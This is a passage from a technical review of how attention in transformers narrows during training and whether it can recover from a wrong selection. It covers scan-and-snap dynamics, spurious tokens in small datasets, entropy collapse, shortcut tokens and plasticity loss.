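where $f_l$ is the token's normalised weight and $g_l$ measures how much its output scores favour the correct answer over the model's current prediction. The factor $f_l$ in front means that a token with little attention has little influence on the mixture, so changing its logit barely changes the loss. The output layer also learns a token's scores in proportion to the attention it receives, so $g_l$ tends to be small for the same token.

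Because of these two effects, a distinct token's logit changes at a rate proportional to the square of its normalised weight. The same rule gives frequent tokens their growing lead. At a weight of 0.05, the logit changes 400 times more slowly than at a weight near 1, even if new errors have fully restored the signal. This is an inference from the equations, since Tian and colleagues do not discuss recovery.

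The factor of 400 assumes that the output scores match the current attention. A token that lost attention late in training may still have the scores it learned earlier, and its logit would then move about 20 times more slowly, rather than 400 times. The output layer can also raise a token's scores while the token still receives little attention.

In Yüksel and colleagues' model, a head selects positions instead of tokens, and the softmax slows changes in its attention in a similar way. If a head splits its attention between two positions, the share *s* on one of them changes at a rate proportional to $(s(1-s))^2$. With 95% on one position, attention moves about 28 times more slowly than with an even split, for the same error and value matrix. If all the attention is on one position, it does not move, however large the error is. This differs from snapping, where the error itself has faded.

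### How long recovery takes in a small example

A small example shows how much the output layer can speed up recovery. Two equally frequent classes share a query token and a misleading token *s*, and each class *i* has one useful token, *aᵢ*. There are two possible answers. Attention has already narrowed onto *s*, but new data have made the output scores of *s* equal for both answers. The output scores of *aᵢ* start at zero.

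Let *y* be the lead that *aᵢ* alone gives the correct answer, *D* the rise in its attention logit relative to that of *s*, and $R_0$ the starting ratio of attention on *aᵢ* to attention on *s*. With a learning-rate ratio *r*, the one-layer equations give

$$D + \frac{R_0^2}{2}\left(e^{2D}-1\right) = \frac{3r}{4}\,y^2.$$

Solving them over time, with an output learning rate of 0.1, gives the following values.

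| Learning-rate ratio | Starting attention on *aᵢ* | Steps until the correct answer has a probability of 90% | Attention on *aᵢ* when that probability is 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 120 | 89% |
| 1 | 5% | 490 | 89% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 200 | 56% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 5,200 | 30% |

When both layers learn at the same rate, the bad start makes learning take about four times as long, and attention then recovers fully. When the output layer learns a hundred times faster, learning takes about 26 times as long. Most of the attention is still on *s* when the predictions are nearly perfect, because large output scores have again made up for weak attention.

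So the squared weight exaggerates the delay, at least in this example, because the scores of *aᵢ* grow during recovery and strengthen the push on attention. But the example also leaves out part of the recovery time, since it starts after the model has unlearned the misleading scores of *s*. A bad selection can persist without harming predictions on the new data.

### Small datasets

A common token can look distinct in a small dataset, as Tian and colleagues warned, and the risk depends mainly on how often the token occurs. Suppose that a token carries no information about the answer, and that its *k* occurrences are in separate, independent sequences. With two equally likely classes, the chance that they all fall in the same class is

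$$2\left(\tfrac12\right)^k = 2^{\,1-k}.$$

An uninformative token has a 25% chance of looking distinct if it occurs three times, but only about a 0.2% chance if it occurs ten times.

The risk is much larger when one class dominates the data, a case that the original analysis excludes by assuming equally frequent classes.

| Occurrences of the token | Looks distinct with classes split 50/50 | Looks distinct with classes split 90/10 |
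|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 73% |
| 5 | 6% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 35% |

Rare tokens are therefore most often mistaken for distinct tokens, but scanning also drops rare tokens early. If a reliable distinct token starts with 100 times as much attention as a rare one, its logit initially rises 10,000 times faster. The squared weight that could slow recovery also protects the model from most chance patterns. It doesn't do so when a class has no frequent distinct token, because the rare ones then have no strong competitor.

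A more dangerous case is a frequent token that appears with only one answer because of how the data was collected. If every review of a certain actor's films in a training set is positive, the actor's name is a distinct token there, and more data from the same source will not correct this. Tian and colleagues suggest that prior knowledge could help suppress such tokens without a large dataset. The starting logits in their model act as a prior, so one could give a suspect token a low starting logit, though they do not test this.

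### Ways in which attention can still change

In other models, attention can change after it has narrowed, but the changes do not always correct a wrong selection. The rebound predicted for nonlinear MLPs returns some attention to weaker tokens but does not necessarily remove it from a misleading one. *JoMA* even describes early narrowing as protection against learning spurious correlations in the lower layers.

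Dilution through trained embeddings is a better counterexample, because attention does move away from a token it had focused on. But it happens while the prediction error is still large, whereas the worry about snapping is about a model whose error has almost disappeared.

With several heads, one head can pick up a pattern that the others have missed. Yüksel and colleagues' proof of this requires the head that switches patterns to keep some attention outside the two strongest patterns. If that attention is exactly zero, it stays zero, and the mechanism that moves the head fully to its new pattern is absent. A softmax with finite logits never gives exactly zero, but a very small value could slow the move.

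After snapping, attention continues to drift slowly in favour of the most frequent distinct token. If the selection is wrong, this drift makes it more extreme unless new errors change its direction.

### Entropy collapse and unstable training

Very sharp attention can also disrupt training, though apparently for a different reason. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) found that very low attention entropy often came with an oscillating or diverging loss. They tested the connection on a Vision Transformer, which classifies images by treating small patches as tokens. They multiplied all the attention logits by ten at a chosen point in a 100-epoch run.

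When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, entropy in the first block fell to near zero and training became unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, entropy fell less and then recovered, but the model ended with lower accuracy than one left alone.

The later test shows that attention can widen again after a sudden sharpening. However, multiplying the logits by ten makes the model's existing preferences more extreme without giving it misleading evidence. The lower accuracy could also come from disturbing attention in general, since performance also dropped when Zhai and colleagues made attention much more diffuse.

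Their measurements also suggest that snapping is not the cause. Entropy collapse usually comes with large gradients, while snapping results from a shrinking gradient. To prevent the collapse, they rescaled the weights in every linear layer. All eight training configurations they tested then converged, including seven that had diverged without the rescaling. Because the rescaling changed the whole network, the improvement does not show how much of the problem came from attention.

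A later paper, *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (2025), describes two kinds of attention collapse, both of which can bring entropy near zero. In benign collapse, the attention map is close to an identity matrix, so each token attends almost only to itself, and training proceeds normally. In malignant collapse, the map is also sparse but has low rank, meaning that its rows largely repeat a few patterns, and training usually crashes. We therefore cannot tell from an entropy curve alone whether attention's selection is harmful.

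Attention can even be collapsed before the model has seen any data. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) shows that with badly chosen initial weights, queries attend to a small, fixed set of tokens whatever the input is, and the model fails to train. The size of the initial weights causes this collapse, so it cannot be snapping, which needs an output layer that has already learned.

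### Long plateaus before attention narrows

In some tasks attention narrows late. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which only one token determines the answer. Under uniform attention, that token contributes little to the mixture, so the output weights learn slowly, and attention can't narrow until they have made progress, as in scan and snap. Once both are changing, they reinforce each other, and the loss falls suddenly.

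In their simplified model, the length of the initial plateau grows roughly as

$$\frac{T\sqrt d}{B},$$

where *T* is the number of tokens in the input, *d* their dimension and *B* the number of times the relevant token appears. Doubling the length of the input therefore doubles the wait, and repeating the relevant token twice halves it. A two-layer transformer trained with Adam showed the same trends with different exponents. Weak evidence here delays the narrowing, which reduces the danger of an early mistake.

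Repetition in the training data can bring this risk back. In a second task, the model saw pairs of tokens followed by a query token, and had to find the pair that began with the query and give its second token. When the query appeared in several pairs, choosing its most frequent partner often worked. Moderate repetition made the ability emerge up to four times sooner. Heavy repetition led to strategies that failed on test data without repetition, though test accuracy began to rise late in training.

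This sequence of fast learning, a poor strategy and a late recovery looks very much like premature commitment, but Zucchet and colleagues attribute the late improvement to the few training examples without repetition. Those examples have very little weight in the average loss, which could make recovery slow even if attention could still change. Their measurements of plateau length and accuracy do not show whether frozen attention contributed.

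*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tests the role of attention more directly by adding a bonus to the attention scores of the correct pattern. In one setting, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bonus but converged in under 1,000 with it, so finding the pattern was the bottleneck. The unaided models had not found any pattern, so we can't infer from this result how hard it is to leave a wrong one. Adding the bonus to a wrong pattern and later removing it would test that.

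### Shortcut tokens

A shortcut token is one that predicts the answer in the training data without being a good reason for it. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names in film reviews as shortcuts whose effect they could control. They found attention heads that focused on the names and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. Switching off only these heads reduced the model's reliance on the shortcut.

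Eshuijs and colleagues call these "premature decisions", meaning premature within the processing of a single review. Their findings show that attention can carry a shortcut in a trained model, but not when the heads formed during training or whether they would have stopped attending to the names if later training reviews had contradicted the shortcut.

An older experiment shows that tokens shared by every example can also serve as a shortcut, not only distinct ones. In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (2020), a text classifier could attend only to the first five words of a text and four meaningless default tokens that appeared in every example. Averaged over ten runs, it gave the default tokens more than half of its attention, and their weights differed by class. The attention query was computed from the whole text, so the model could encode the answer in how it divided attention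 among the default tokens.

Scan and snap could not produce this pattern, because its query is a single token and the default tokens would count as common. The experiment shows another way attention can settle on uninformative tokens. More evidence would not necessarily correct this, since the shortcut works on every example.

### Fine-tuning and continued training

If snapping makes attention hard to change, a model that has trained longer on one dataset should adapt less well to another. Wang trained BERT models on film-review sentiment for one epoch or eight, then fine-tuned them on a second film-review dataset. The models trained for eight epochs had sharper attention, and the gradients reaching their layers were roughly 20 times smaller.

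They nevertheless ended with higher accuracy under every fine-tuning method, including 91.3% against 90.5% when all layers could change. Both datasets require the same kind of judgement about the same kind of text, so the old selection probably remained useful. The small gradients may then mean the model already had little to correct.

Wang also tried to reopen attention with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small additions to them. Adding them only around the layers with sharp attention or weak gradients gave 91.59% accuracy, compared with 91.46% for adding them around all layers. With three random seeds and standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.23 points, this difference is too small to support the method. Wang acknowledges that low entropy is only correlated with the supposed blockage, and proposes changing the attention temperature to test whether one causes the other.

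Research on loss of plasticity, a trained network's declining ability to learn new tasks, covers larger changes in the data. Attention contributes to this loss but does not seem to fully explain it. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) measures the share of heads whose attention has become too concentrated and the share whose attention has become too diffuse, and finds that neither fully accounts for the loss. In one layer of its 106-million-parameter model, attention became too diffuse after the first few training cycles, the opposite of what we would expect if it had committed too early.

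*Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that attention layers become increasingly unstable over a sequence of tasks, while feed-forward (MLP) layers deteriorate even more. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) finds that raising the effective learning rate again can restore much of a network's early ability to learn new features. This would also speed up recovery in the scan-and-snap equations, but because it affects the whole network, its success does not show that attention was the part that was stuck.

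To isolate the effect of snapping, one could train a model on data in which a misleading token is distinct, then switch to data in which it is common. One copy of the model would continue unchanged, a second would have its attention logits reset to zero, and a third would have its output layer reset. If only the attention reset led to fast recovery, the old attention pattern would be the likely cause of the delay. Repeating the switch before and after the error has faded, while recording the gradient that reaches the attention logits, would show whether snapping slows recovery.
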